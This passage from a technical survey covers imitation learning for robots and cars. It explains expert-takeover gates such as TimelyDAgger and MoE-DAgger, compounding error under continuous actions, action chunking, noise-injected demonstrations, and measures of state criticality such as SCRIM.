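The tube shows where the expert usually goes, not where failure is close. A learner in an equally safe lane could trigger the gate, while one driving along a cliff edge, as the expert does, would not. The gate must also track the learner's progress through the task. A car held up for ten seconds in traffic would be compared with the wrong part of the tube. If the tube is too narrow, the method becomes behaviour cloning, and if it is too wide, training stops before the policy is good.

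### Gates for large robot models

Many current robots run on *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Three gates from 2026 suit robots that learn long tasks from images. In their main comparisons, each method gets about the same amount of expert control, so a more efficient gate would lead to a better policy rather than fewer expert hours.

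Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, monitor the features that pass from the part of the model that interprets the scene to the part that generates movements. They first find the main directions in which these features vary during ordinary demonstrations. The gate fires when too much of the current feature vector z lies outside those directions:

$$\lVert (I-P)(z-\mu)\rVert>\gamma$$

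Here μ is the average feature vector and P keeps only the part of a vector along the main directions. After each takeover, the limit γ goes down if the expert began by undoing the robot's last movement, which means the takeover came late. It goes up if the robot would have done much the same as the expert, which means the takeover came early.

To test whether timing matters, Zhao and colleagues had the expert take over at a fixed step in a task that involved opening a drawer and grasping an object. Trained on the same number of expert actions, the robot succeeded in 42% of attempts when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had waited until step 80. In the early takeovers, many of the expert actions covered movements the robot could already make.

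TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. In one cube-stacking task it reached 81%, compared with 49% for cloning from complete demonstrations, 34% for Diff-DAgger (which gates on the policy's own training loss), and 29% for a human-gated method. However, a rule that fired on failure stood in for the human, and a program supplied the corrections, so the result doesn't show that TimelyDAgger times takeovers better than a person would.

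Li, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a separate model that watches the video, reads the instruction and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Let ρ<sub>n</sub> be the rank correlation between time and estimated progress over the last n steps, which is 1 if progress rises steadily and −1 if it falls steadily. The gate fires if

$$\big(\rho_{75}<-0.9 \;\text{ and progress has dropped by at least } 0.05\big)\quad\text{or}\quad \rho_{225}<0$$

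The first test detects sudden setbacks, such as a dropped object, and the second detects when the robot is stuck, perhaps because it keeps missing its grasp. The gate doesn't use the policy's internals, so Li and colleagues could use the same settings on eight tasks.

The measure of detection was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs in which the gate fires and the share of successful runs in which it does not. At its most accurate settings, the gate scored at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks, higher than five other gates, including ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger. More accurate settings gave later alarms. In failed runs, the average alarm came about a fifth of the way through the time allowed at a balanced accuracy of 0.80, and between 30% and 45% of the way through at 0.95.

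After two rounds of human corrections, a real robot's success rate at stacking blocks rose from 65% to 80%. Diff-DAgger reached 70%, and ThriftyDAgger fell to 55%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the lead over Diff-DAgger is two more successes.

Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-DAgger*, built a gate for tasks with a known order of phases. Their robot pushes a cube along a shelf in five phases, from approach to return. Its policy has a sub-network for each phase and a *router* that decides how much weight each one gets. When the weights are spread out, the router is unsure which phase it is in. But they also spread out for a moment whenever the robot moves normally from one phase to the next. The gate ignores those moments and fires if:

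- the weights stay spread out for five steps outside a normal transition;
- a transition takes longer than 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds; or
- the router favours an earlier phase for three steps in a row.

The methods that collected extra data all used nearly the same amount of human control time, about 115 seconds for the lower shelf and 128 for the upper one. The table gives success rates over 50 test runs.

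| Source of the extra data | Lower shelf | Upper shelf |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 52% | 48% |
| More complete demonstrations | 58% | 46% |
| Takeovers chosen by a person | 72% | 68% |
| Router gate that ignores phases | 62% | 52% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 84% | 68% |
| Disagreement between successive predictions | 82% | 72% |
| MoE-DAgger | 84% | 78% |

Two minutes of well-chosen corrections helped far more than two minutes of extra demonstrations, but the advantage over the next best gate is small enough to be due to chance.

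### Why most alarms can be false

A balanced accuracy of 0.96 sounds close to perfect, but its practical meaning depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a gate fires in 96% of failing runs and, wrongly, in 4% of successful ones. If one run in 100 fails, 10,000 runs divide as follows:

| | Gate fires | Gate stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failing runs | 96 | 4 |
| 9,900 successful runs | 396 | 9,504 |

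Only 96 of the 492 alarms are real, or about one in five. If half of all runs failed, 96% of the alarms would be real. Li and colleagues deliberately tested on tasks where the learner both succeeded and failed fairly often, which is sensible for comparing gates, but a reliable robot rarely fails. As the learner improves, a smaller share of the same gate's alarms are real, falling to about one in 40 when one run in 1,000 fails.

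Gates with the same balanced accuracy can also make very different errors. A gate that catches every failure but wrongly fires on 8% of successes scores 0.96, and only one in nine of its alarms would be real here. A gate that never fires wrongly but misses 8% of failures gets the same score. The first may be the better choice for a car and the second for a robot that folds towels.

Four out of five alarms from the gate in the table are false, but the expert can still ignore more than 95% of runs. False alarms are a major problem mainly when interruptions are disruptive or people stop taking the alarms seriously. If one run in 100 fails, the gate could fire on only about 0.1% of successful runs for nine in ten alarms to be real.

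### Human gates in a large model

Some developers of large robot models still rely on a person to decide when to take over. The appliance maker Midea developed DeMaVLA, a model with 6.6 billion parameters that folds laundry with two robot arms. Su, Zhu and colleagues (*DeMaVLA*, 2026) first trained it on about 5,000 hours of demonstrations of two-armed robots. They then let it fold clothes while an operator watched and took over whenever the robot entered an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state. As in HG-DAgger, they added only the operator's corrections to the training data.

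The folding dataset contained 37 hours of data, nearly 22 of them for shirts, the first task. Towels, the last task, needed only 3 hours because the robot carried over skills from one garment to the next. In the tests, the robot had to take an item from a basket, spread it out and fold it within five minutes. A single policy succeeded in 92.5% of attempts across shirts, skirts, trousers and towels, compared with 76.3% for π0, an existing robot model that Su and colleagues trained to fold the same items.

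The comparison doesn't show how much the corrections contributed, because the two models also differ in design and earlier training. The earlier training clearly mattered. With the same shirt-folding data, a version with 500 hours of earlier training succeeded in 55% of attempts, while the version with 5,000 hours succeeded in all 20 of its attempts.

Su and colleagues suggest using the rate of human takeovers to decide when to stop collecting corrections. The rate can fall because the robot is improving, but it would also fall if the operator became less attentive.

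### Missed and late alarms

A missed alarm is more serious under a machine gate, because the expert may not be watching. In the ring-threading task, Hoque and colleagues also ran the trained robots with their gates on and a person ready to help. The person could not help when a gate failed to call in time. ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded in all 20 attempts, SafeDAgger's in 17 and LazyDAgger's in only 11.

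Heo and colleagues checked the timing of their gate's alarms by replaying it on 100 recorded runs, 65 of which had failed. For each type of failure, they defined a period in which an alarm would be useful; for collisions, it ended at the moment of contact. At the gate's working settings, its first alarm fell within that period in 46 of the 65 failures. In many of the other 19, the robot pushed the cube but not far enough. Nobody took over in this test, so it can't show whether the well-timed alarms would have saved those runs.

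Reward-DAgger can call in the expert only after progress has stalled or reversed, and a robot may fumble for several seconds before then. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it a poor fit for high-risk tasks and for failures that are hard to undo. A gate that predicts trouble is more likely to call the expert in time. Zhang and Cho trained a version of SafeDAgger to predict disagreement between the learner and the expert one second ahead, and its results were similar to the original's.

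A person who is doing something else often needs more than one second to take over. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres in the two seconds that a distracted driver might need to look up and take the wheel. MoE-DAgger's robot arm avoids this problem by holding still until the operator is ready. A car in fast traffic cannot safely stop and wait, so its gate must fire earlier and will probably produce more false alarms.

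### The burden on people

Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With the machine gates, the participants played a memory card game between calls, while with HG-DAgger they watched all three robots instead.

The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though participants gave the robots their full attention with HG-DAgger. The number of human actions fell only from 198 to 179, so most of the benefit came from better-timed help and from not having to watch the robots. Participants found 18 pairs of cards with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them 22 times per session, and 33 with ThriftyDAgger, which interrupted them 8 times. They also reported more frustration and mental effort with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger than with the other two methods.

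Most other comparisons count only the time the expert is in control or the actions the expert takes. Heo and colleagues' figure of two minutes per shelf excludes the time the operator spent standing by and the work of marking the phases in each recording. If a person has to stay next to the robot anyway, a gate that halves the minutes of control may save that person little time.

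## How fast errors grow when actions are continuous

Most of the guarantees so far limit how often the learner disagrees with the expert. That works when the choice is left, straight or right. But a steering angle is a real number, and a network that should output 3.20 degrees will output 3.21 or 3.18. It disagrees with the expert at every step, so counting disagreements can't distinguish a nearly perfect driver from a very bad one.

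*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, by Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie, illustrates the problem with a learner copying an unknown curve from n exact samples. If the curve's slope never exceeds 1, the typical error falls to about 1/n, but in the worst case the learner is still slightly wrong at almost every new point. The log-loss guarantee for discrete actions also fails, because it requires exact agreement in most runs. Rounding the angles to a grid would restore exact agreement but introduce a rounding error, which can grow like any other error.

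What matters for continuous actions is the size of each error and what happens to it afterwards.

### Stability

A system is *stable* if the effect of a small push dies away. Let x<sub>t</sub> be the car's distance from the expert's path at step t, and u<sub>t</sub> the correction from the steering:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$$

With no correction and a = 0.9, a deviation of 1 centimetre shrinks to 0.05 millimetres in 50 steps. With a = 1.1, it grows to 117 centimetres. If the steering also adds a fresh error of 1 millimetre at every step, the accumulated errors level off at 1 centimetre when a = 0.9 and add another 116 centimetres to the deviation when a = 1.1.

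A system is *open-loop stable* if deviations shrink under a fixed sequence of commands that doesn't depend on the state. It is *closed-loop stable* under a policy if deviations shrink when that policy chooses commands based on the state. A policy can stabilise an unstable system or destabilise a stable one. For example, if each step multiplies a deviation x by 1.1, adding the reaction u = −0.6x lowers that factor to 0.5. If the factor is 0.9, adding u = 0.2x raises it to 1.1.

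The formal definition compares two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and commands u and u′. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

$$\lVert x_t-x'_t\rVert\le C\rho^{\,t-1}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert$$

Here ρ is the factor by which old differences shrink at each step, and C allows for some growth before they shrink. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

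If the learner's own closed loop is stable, its loss is at most a constant times its total error on the recordings. For C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and a policy whose command changes by at most one unit per unit of state, the constant is 30, regardless of the run's length. But a learner can closely match recordings of the expert's closed loop and still have an unstable closed loop of its own.

### Two systems with the same recordings

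Simchowitz and colleagues base their main result on two systems that produce identical recordings but need different reactions. With one choice of their constants, the state is two numbers, p and q, and the learner controls two commands, u and v.

| | Next p | Next q |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.2p + 0.3q + u | −0.3p + 0.6q + v |
| System B | −0.95p + 0.3q + u | 0.6q + v |

Both systems are open-loop stable. In system A, p would grow by a fifth at each step without q, but a positive p lowers q, which then brings p back down.

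Each system has its own expert, which returns p to zero in a single step. In the recordings p is already zero, so both experts apply the same action, u = −0.3q, to keep it there, while q shrinks to 0.6 of its value at each step.

The learner has to copy u = −0.3q, but doing so removes the link that kept p from growing in system A. The learner therefore also has to respond to p itself, say with u = kp − 0.3q. Each step then multiplies p by 1.2 + k in system A and by k − 0.95 in system B. Deviations shrink in system A only if k lies between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system B only if k lies between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise, k = −0.125, lets p grow by 7.5% per step in either system. Issuing no commands would be stable in both, but it would not copy the expert.

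Something still has to knock p away from zero. In the full proof, half the runs start in a separate region where the right action follows a complicated curve, which the learner can only approximate from n demonstrations. Its error there, ε<sub>n</sub>, carries over into p. The resulting loss is at least on the order of

$$1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n$$

up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

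This limit applies to *simple* policies, whose average action varies smoothly with the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It holds however the learner uses the recordings, even if the learner knows the cost function. Knowing how the system responds to commands would help, because the learner could then reject any policy that makes the system unstable.

In simulations of such a system, the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings fell during training, but its deviation in actual runs rose. Purely random commands did better over time than every learned policy, because the system damped the random errors, while the learned policies kept reacting to their own deviations and enlarging them.

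More complicated policies can sometimes avoid this. If the factor a in the one-dimensional example is unknown but is either 1.1 or −1.1, the learner can alternate between the corrections for the two values. One of the first two attempts brings the deviation to zero, but a wrong first attempt makes it 2.2 times as large, which could put a car driving beside a ditch into it.

If the system may be open-loop unstable, a learner that has only the expert's recordings cannot in general avoid exponential error growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss can then reach the order of 2<sup>H</sup>ε<sub>n</sub>, again up to a cap, whatever policy the learner's algorithm produces. Twenty doublings turn an error of one in a million into an error of about one. The proof uses a worst-case system that needs more state variables as runs get longer (about 30 for 20 steps), so not every unstable system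 behaves this way.

The same paper proves that the loss from plain cloning grows only in proportion to the horizon if the recorded states are spread smoothly in every direction around the expert's path, the policies are smooth, and the expert's closed loop is stable. In the example, a learner could tell which reaction the expert uses from a few recordings in which p differs from zero, but a skilled expert seldom produces them.

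### Acting in blocks

In the two-system example, the learner's own reactions cause the errors to grow, so reacting less often may help. In *action chunking*, a policy observes the state, outputs a block of actions, and carries out some or all of them before observing the state again. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough blocks prevent exponential error growth when the system is open-loop stable.

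In the one-dimensional car, for example, a deviation x left alone shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step, but the learner reacts with u = 0.2x, so the combined factor is 1.1 and the deviation grows. The mistake doesn't appear in the recordings because the expert keeps x at zero. The same reaction would be harmless in a system where a deviation left alone changed sign and shrank to 0.95 of its size at each step, because the combined factor would be −0.75 and the deviation would still shrink.

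If the learner plans a block for the wrong system, its commands are 0.2, −0.15, 0.11, −0.08 and so on, times the deviation it saw at the start. They fade because the deviation would fade in the system they were planned for. Meanwhile the real car absorbs them. Starting from a deviation of 1, the results are:

| Actions per block | Deviation after 8 steps | Deviation after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
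| 1 | 2.1 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

Blocks of two actions are enough in this case. In the general theorem, the required block length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and the policy. Beyond that length, the total squared deviation is at most a constant times the total squared error on the recordings, regardless of the horizon. The theorem requires the policy to be stable in some system, but that system need not resemble the real one. Planning a long block but carrying out only its first action doesn't help, because the learner still reacts at every step.

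Many robot arms come close to meeting the stability condition by design, because the network outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the joints towards them. Zhang and colleagues tested blocks of actions on a simulated arm doing a precise assembly task. The expert was a deterministic program, and the learner saw the full state. Carrying out somewhat longer blocks raised the success rate sharply, while training the network to predict further ahead had a smaller effect. The arm performed worse again when the blocks were very long.

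The longest blocks of actions lasted about a second and a half. A car that committed to its actions for that long couldn't brake for a pedestrian who stepped out partway through. Chunking was also disastrous for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that lacks a stabilising low-level controller.

### What blocks do for robots in practice

Two studies from August 2026 tested whether long blocks help mainly by reducing compounding error. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to screw a leg onto a table top. They wrote one expert program that acted only on the current and previous states, and another with hidden habits modelled on people, such as pauses of varying length and repeated attempts to line up the leg.

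With 200 or more demonstrations from the expert without hidden habits, the learner did best when it looked again after every action. With 100 demonstrations, blocks of four actions were best, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to compounding error. With the expert that had hidden habits, medium-length blocks were best even when data were plentiful. Zeng and colleagues also gave each learner three rounds of 40 human-gated corrections. This made the best block length slightly shorter for the expert without hidden habits and had no noticeable effect for the other.

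Their explanation is that the network received only the last two frames, which didn't show how long it had already paused, and that a long block carries it through the pause. If so, a longer memory should also help, and it did. Among networks trained on 1,000 demonstrations with hidden habits, those that received 12 to 20 frames and used blocks shorter than four succeeded in up to 93.2% of attempts, while the best two-frame network, with blocks of six, reached 90.6%. The longer memory therefore gave slightly better results and didn't require the network to act for long periods without new frames.

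Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared action chunking with delayed policies, which choose one action at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. Across 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, delayed policies matched or beat chunking. They make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so making fewer decisions cannot explain the gain. The human experts' actions were easiest to predict from the image ten steps back, which suggests that people act on what they saw a moment ago. Lazzati and colleagues still credit part of the benefit to lower compounding error, because an older image is less affected by the policy's latest mistakes.

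*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured whether the arms are stable to begin with, using twelve simulated tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the remaining commands unchanged, and recorded whether the gap between the two runs grew. Most states gave no clear result, but among those that did, the gap grew more often than it shrank. Over 24 steps, the median rate amounted to growth of about 24% in human demonstrations of moving a can and about 50% in a task with a square nut. Giving the policy a new observation at every step rarely turned clear growth into clear shrinkage.

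These measurements are compatible with the chunking theorem, because Goyal found that most of the growth comes soon after the error, and the formal definition allows early growth through the constant C. But the measurements cast doubt on the idea that a robot arm's errors simply die out between observations. Together with the two August studies, they suggest that much of chunking's success comes from the way people demonstrate.

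### Adding noise to some demonstrations

In an unstable system, acting in blocks gives errors more time to grow, and the 2<sup>H</sup> limit rules out any method that leaves the recordings as they are. The recordings themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues prove that random noise is enough if the dynamics and the policies are smooth and the expert's closed loop is stable. Their procedure needs only one round of data collection:

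1. The expert performs half the demonstrations normally.
2. In the other half, the system adds a random error of size up to σ to each action as it executes it, but records the action the expert intended.
3. The learner trains on both halves by behaviour cloning.

The unstable car has a factor of 1.1, and the expert reacts with u = −0.6x. In a clean demonstration x stays at zero, so the recordings fit any reaction proportional to x, including u = −0.05x, which leaves a factor of 1.05, so errors still grow. When noise moves the car to x = 2 and x = −1, the expert commands −1.2 and 0.6, and those two points are enough to recover the coefficient −0.6.

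The proof shows that a robot with dozens of state variables doesn't need examples of deviations in every direction. The learner's mistakes and the noise both reach the state through the controls, so they push it in much the same directions. The noise pushes the state furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most examples, while those where errors hardly grow get few. Nonlinearity in the dynamics can carry a deviation of size d into other directions, but only by an amount on the order of d², which is tiny when d is small.

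With constants dropped, the guarantee is

$$\text{total squared deviation}\;\lesssim\;\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{total squared error on the mixed recordings}$$

The limit now grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. For the same error on the recordings, doubling the noise level σ cuts the limit to a quarter, up to a maximum σ that depends on how sharply the policy and the dynamics curve.

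The clean half of the recordings matters because noise can keep the expert off its own path. When there are many controls, random errors nearly always push the state about the same distance off the path, so the noisy recordings may contain almost no states on it. A learner could then fit all the noisy recordings and still act wrongly on the path, with a deviation proportional to σ², but one clean run would expose the mistake.

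The theorem doesn't require random pushes to add up to a large deviation. They seldom do, which looked like a weakness earlier, but a learner that corrects small deviations never reaches large ones. This is true only if the learner's errors are small to begin with.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body whose runs end early if it falls. The experts were trained networks, each run lasted up to 300 steps, and learners were scored by task reward. On HalfCheetah, enough noise raised the learner's reward well above plain cloning and to about the level of DAgger and DART, which both collected data over five rounds. More noise was generally better, even when it changed each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance collapsed when the data recorded the noisy action instead of the intended one. The share of clean runs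 made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

On Humanoid, plain noise improved the learner reliably, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. The researchers attribute the worse results to the poor policies that DAgger ran during training and the overly aggressive shape of DART's noise. At its highest level, plain noise also made the expert fall often enough to shorten the recordings to about 80% of their full length, which the researchers accepted.

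### Training for stability

A learner that knows how its system responds to commands can avoid the problem by choosing a stable policy. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, build this preference into training and leave the demonstrations unchanged. Near a recorded state, a small deviation z changes at the rate Az, where the matrix A combines a model of the dynamics with the slope of the policy network. Deviations shrink if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, so the loss penalises any that don't:

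$$L(\theta)=\sum_{j}\Big[\lVert \pi_\theta(s_j)-a_j\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\max\big(0,\operatorname{Re}\sigma_i(A_j)\big)\Big]$$

Here σ<sub>i</sub>(A<sub>j</sub>) are the eigenvalues at recorded state j, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Often the robot has a model of its own motion but not of its surroundings. The method then penalises both instability in the robot's motion and strong reactions to the surroundings, because such reactions would make the robot deviate when the surroundings are unfamiliar. Penalties that are too strong stop the robot doing its job. An air-hockey robot, for example, has to react to the puck, so the engineer must balance the penalties against accurate imitation.

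In a real-world test, ten people each demonstrated air hockey for about two and a half minutes, and the robot then tried to hit the puck up to 25 times in a row. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of training data, Stable-BC made more consecutive hits than cloning. With 20 minutes of data from all ten people, the two did about equally well. In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly around seven obstacles while random noise disturbed its actions, and any collision counted as a failure. Stable-BC reached a high success rate with fewer demonstrations than either cloning or DART.

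The penalty applies only at recorded states and to small deviations. It also draws the robot back towards what the expert demonstrated, which is safe only if no obstacle is in the way.

### Random or targeted disturbance

The noise theorem and the SAFE-GIL navigation test use different measures, which explains much of the apparent conflict between them. In the test, random noise did not reduce collisions, but a disturbance aimed at the obstacles did.

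Zhang and colleagues bound the average squared deviation from the expert's path. How tightly this limits the chance of a collision depends on how much room the expert leaves around obstacles. If the total squared deviation averages 0.01 square metres per run and the expert always stays at least half a metre from every obstacle, a collision requires a squared deviation of at least 0.25 square metres, so at most 4% of runs can end in one. If the expert passes within 10 centimetres of one, the same calculation gives a limit of 100%, which is no guarantee. Average deviation also treats a drift away from a pillar the same as a drift towards it.

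The other difference is whether the expert's action changes smoothly with its state. An expert heading straight for a pillar has to go left or right, and moving the starting point by a centimetre can reverse the choice. Near such a point, examples from one side teach the learner the wrong action for the other, and the theorem holds only for very small noise, if it applies at all. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that experts that plan ahead at each step may not be smooth. The navigation expert was a planning program in a space with obstacles, whereas HalfCheetah and Humanoid have no obstacles.

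Random noise can help even when there are obstacles. Noise increased the distance travelled by the simulated racing car, and DART somewhat reduced the four-legged robot's collisions. The quadrotor test in *Stable-BC* included obstacles, collisions and DART, but no targeted disturbance.

To settle the matter, researchers would train a simulated robot to move between pillars, using the same number of demonstrations for every method. Half the demonstrations would be undisturbed, and the rest would have either random or targeted disturbances with the same maximum size. The researchers would vary how much room the expert leaves and whether its route changes gradually or abruptly with its position, and they would measure deviation and collisions in the same runs. Distinguishing a collision rate of 1% from one of 2% would take roughly 2,300 test runs per method, which is feasible in simulation.

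If random noise reduced deviation throughout but reduced collisions only where the expert left plenty of room, the choice of measure would explain the conflict. If the noise did not reduce even deviation when the expert's route changed abruptly, the smoothness assumption would be the cause. If targeted disturbance had no advantage even in tight spaces, its success in the navigation test was probably due to something specific to that task, such as unusually large errors by the learner.

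## Whether critical states can be identified

An engineer has to identify critical states before focusing effort on them. SAFE-GIL uses reachability values to calculate how close failure is, and gates raise an alarm while the learner runs. With recorded demonstrations, someone has to decide which states matter most, which requires a *measure of criticality*, a rule that scores each state. A poor measure can be worse than none because it moves training away from the states that need it.

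### Distance and speed

The easiest measure to compute is the distance between the robot's hand and the object it must handle. Errors tend to matter more near the object, but the hand is just as close once it holds the object securely and the danger has passed.

Another easily computed measure is the size of the action, since people usually slow down for precise work. *AttenA+* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives slow actions more weight in the training loss, for example in inverse proportion to speed, and typically limits the weights to between a half and two. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, average success rose from 97.1% to 98.6%. A real arm succeeded in 194 of 200 attempts, compared with 185 without the weights. With an upper limit of five instead of two, every version tested did slightly worse than no weighting.

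The real-arm test favoured the rule, which gives smaller actions more weight. When Peng and colleagues recorded the demonstrations, they deliberately cut the speed to a third while the arm lined up with an object or released it, so low speed already marked the critical phases. They acknowledge that the rule fails in tasks such as table tennis, where the critical actions are fast. The same problem arises in driving, because emergency braking and swerving are among the largest actions a driver takes and the rule would give them the least weight.

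### Comparing the values of actions

Other measures use Q(s, a), the average return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t$$

Here |A| is the number of possible actions and t is a threshold. On an empty motorway, a slight change of speed or direction makes little difference, so the gap is small. If the car in front brakes hard, only a few actions avoid a crash, so the gap is large.

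To help people decide when to trust a robot, Huang and colleagues showed 60 participants two driving policies, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants who had seen each policy's critical states chose to take control from the weaker policy more often, while those who had seen a one-minute drive or randomly chosen states did not. However, the method identifies critical states using values the policy learned in training, so a car that has never learned to stop at red lights may not rate a red light as critical.

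Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, measure how critical a state is by the variance of Q, the expected return, when every action is equally likely. They tested the measure in a maze with a row of cliffs down the middle and a single gap. In the gap, two of the four moves lead on towards the goal, worth 1 point, and two go over a cliff, worth −1, so the variance is 1. Beside the row of cliffs, only one move in four is fatal, and the variance is 0.75. As expected, the gap scored highest. Karino and colleagues also explain that a place every route passes through need not be critical, because the robot may be able to turn back after a wrong move.

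Both measures treat all actions alike, including ones the learner would never take. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road. The variance may be low because most actions are harmless, even though one sharp turn would send the car into a wall.

The two measures can rank states in the wrong order when errors are small, as most errors by imitation learners are. Suppose a gripper can choose among 21 sideways positions, from −10 to 10 millimetres, and the expert chooses 0. Each position in the table leads to certain success or certain failure. The grasp fails only when the gripper is slightly off, because it then topples the piece. If the gripper is further off, it misses the piece and can try again.

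| State | Positions that fail | Best minus average | Variance | Worst loss from an error of up to 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing an obstacle | 5 to 10 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Grasping a piece | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Inserting a peg | All except 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

Variance is highest for the obstacle, where small errors are harmless, and lowest for the peg, which needs the most precision. The gap between best and average ranks the peg correctly but puts the grasp below the obstacle. Only the last column matches the definition of a critical state.

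### SCRIM

SCRIM (State Criticality Measure) estimates that last column for real tasks. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, calculate it as follows:

1. They train a policy by behaviour cloning and then freeze it, so that it no longer changes.
2. A second network, the *adversary*, adds a disturbance δ to each of the policy's actions. No component of δ can exceed a small limit ε.
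3. The adversary learns by reinforcement learning to make the task fail. It receives −1 when a run succeeds and 0 otherwise.
4. A third network, the *critic*, learns to predict the adversary's return, written Q̄(s, a). Values near 0 mean likely failure and values near −1 mean likely success.
5. For each recorded state, they compare the critic's value for the expert's action with its value for the same action plus the adversary's disturbance.

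The ideal score is

$$C_\epsilon(s)=\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon}\bar Q\big(s,\pi^*(s)+\delta\big)-\bar Q\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big)$$

In practice, SCRIM uses the adversary's disturbance in place of the maximum. Unlike SAFE-GIL, it needs no dynamics model or failure set, only a signal that the task has succeeded and the ability to run the policy many times. Recoverability, μ, allows an error of any size and assumes that the expert takes over afterwards, whereas SCRIM considers a small error after which the learner continues, still disturbed by the adversary.

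For the chess-playing arm, the critic's values might be these, leaving out the discount for later rewards:

| State | Q̄ for the expert's action | Q̄ with the disturbance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through open space | −0.90 | −0.88 | 0.02 |
| Lining up over the king | −0.90 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| King already toppled | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

While the arm lines up, the disturbance cuts the chance of success from 90% to 30%. Once the king has fallen, failure is almost certain whatever the arm does, so the score is low. In a simulated hammering task, the score also peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle.

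Ciftci and colleagues give a theoretical reason for scoring the expert's states, even though the learner will visit others. It is the handover argument behind the guarantee for μ, but with the expert driving first and the learner second, so each action that changes is in a state that the expert's own driving reached. The cost of later drift is already in the value of each action, because the learner acts from then on. For small errors, and again leaving out the discount,

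$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\left[C_\epsilon(s_t)\,\frac{\lVert\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\rVert^2}{\epsilon^2}\right]$$

where the average is over the expert's runs. This is the squared-error loss of behaviour cloning with each state weighted by its criticality. The proof assumes that the value changes smoothly with the action, which is doubtful for a grasp that either holds or slips. It also uses exact values, so it does not guarantee that the trained score is accurate.

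Ciftci and colleagues turn scores into weights by expressing each score as z, the number of standard deviations above the average, and making the weight proportional to e<sup>z/T</sup>. A larger T makes the weights more even. In the cube-stacking task T was about 2, so a state two standard deviations above average counted 2.8 times as much as an average one.

The limit ε must be large enough for some disturbances to matter, but small enough that not every state looks critical. For cube stacking, the limit was 0.005, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. Random errors of up to that size at every step cut the frozen policy's success rate from 72% to 24%.

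### Results of weighting and selection

The main tests used four simulated tasks. For each measure, Ciftci and colleagues trained one policy on all the data with weights, and another on a quarter of the recorded states, with high-scoring states more likely to be included. The table gives success rates in per cent over 100 runs.

| Measure | Cube stacking | Turning a tap | Peg insertion | Hammering | Average | Average with a quarter of the data |
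|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all states equal) | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 | 47.0 |
| Distance to object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Small actions | 41 | 21 | 5 | 69 | 34.0 | 29.5 |
| Variance of values | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 | 47.8 |
| Best minus average value | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| SCRIM | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 | 54.0 |

With SCRIM's weights, the average success rate rose from 48.5% to 61.5%. The gains in cube stacking and hammering are too large to be due to chance in the test runs, but the gain on the tap task could be. Weighting by distance gave very poor results, probably because the policy got too little training on reaching the object.

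A quarter of the data chosen with SCRIM gave 54.0%, more than the full set without weights. But a random quarter gave 47.0%, so most of the recordings were redundant. Selection saves storage and training time, but the expert still has to record everything first.

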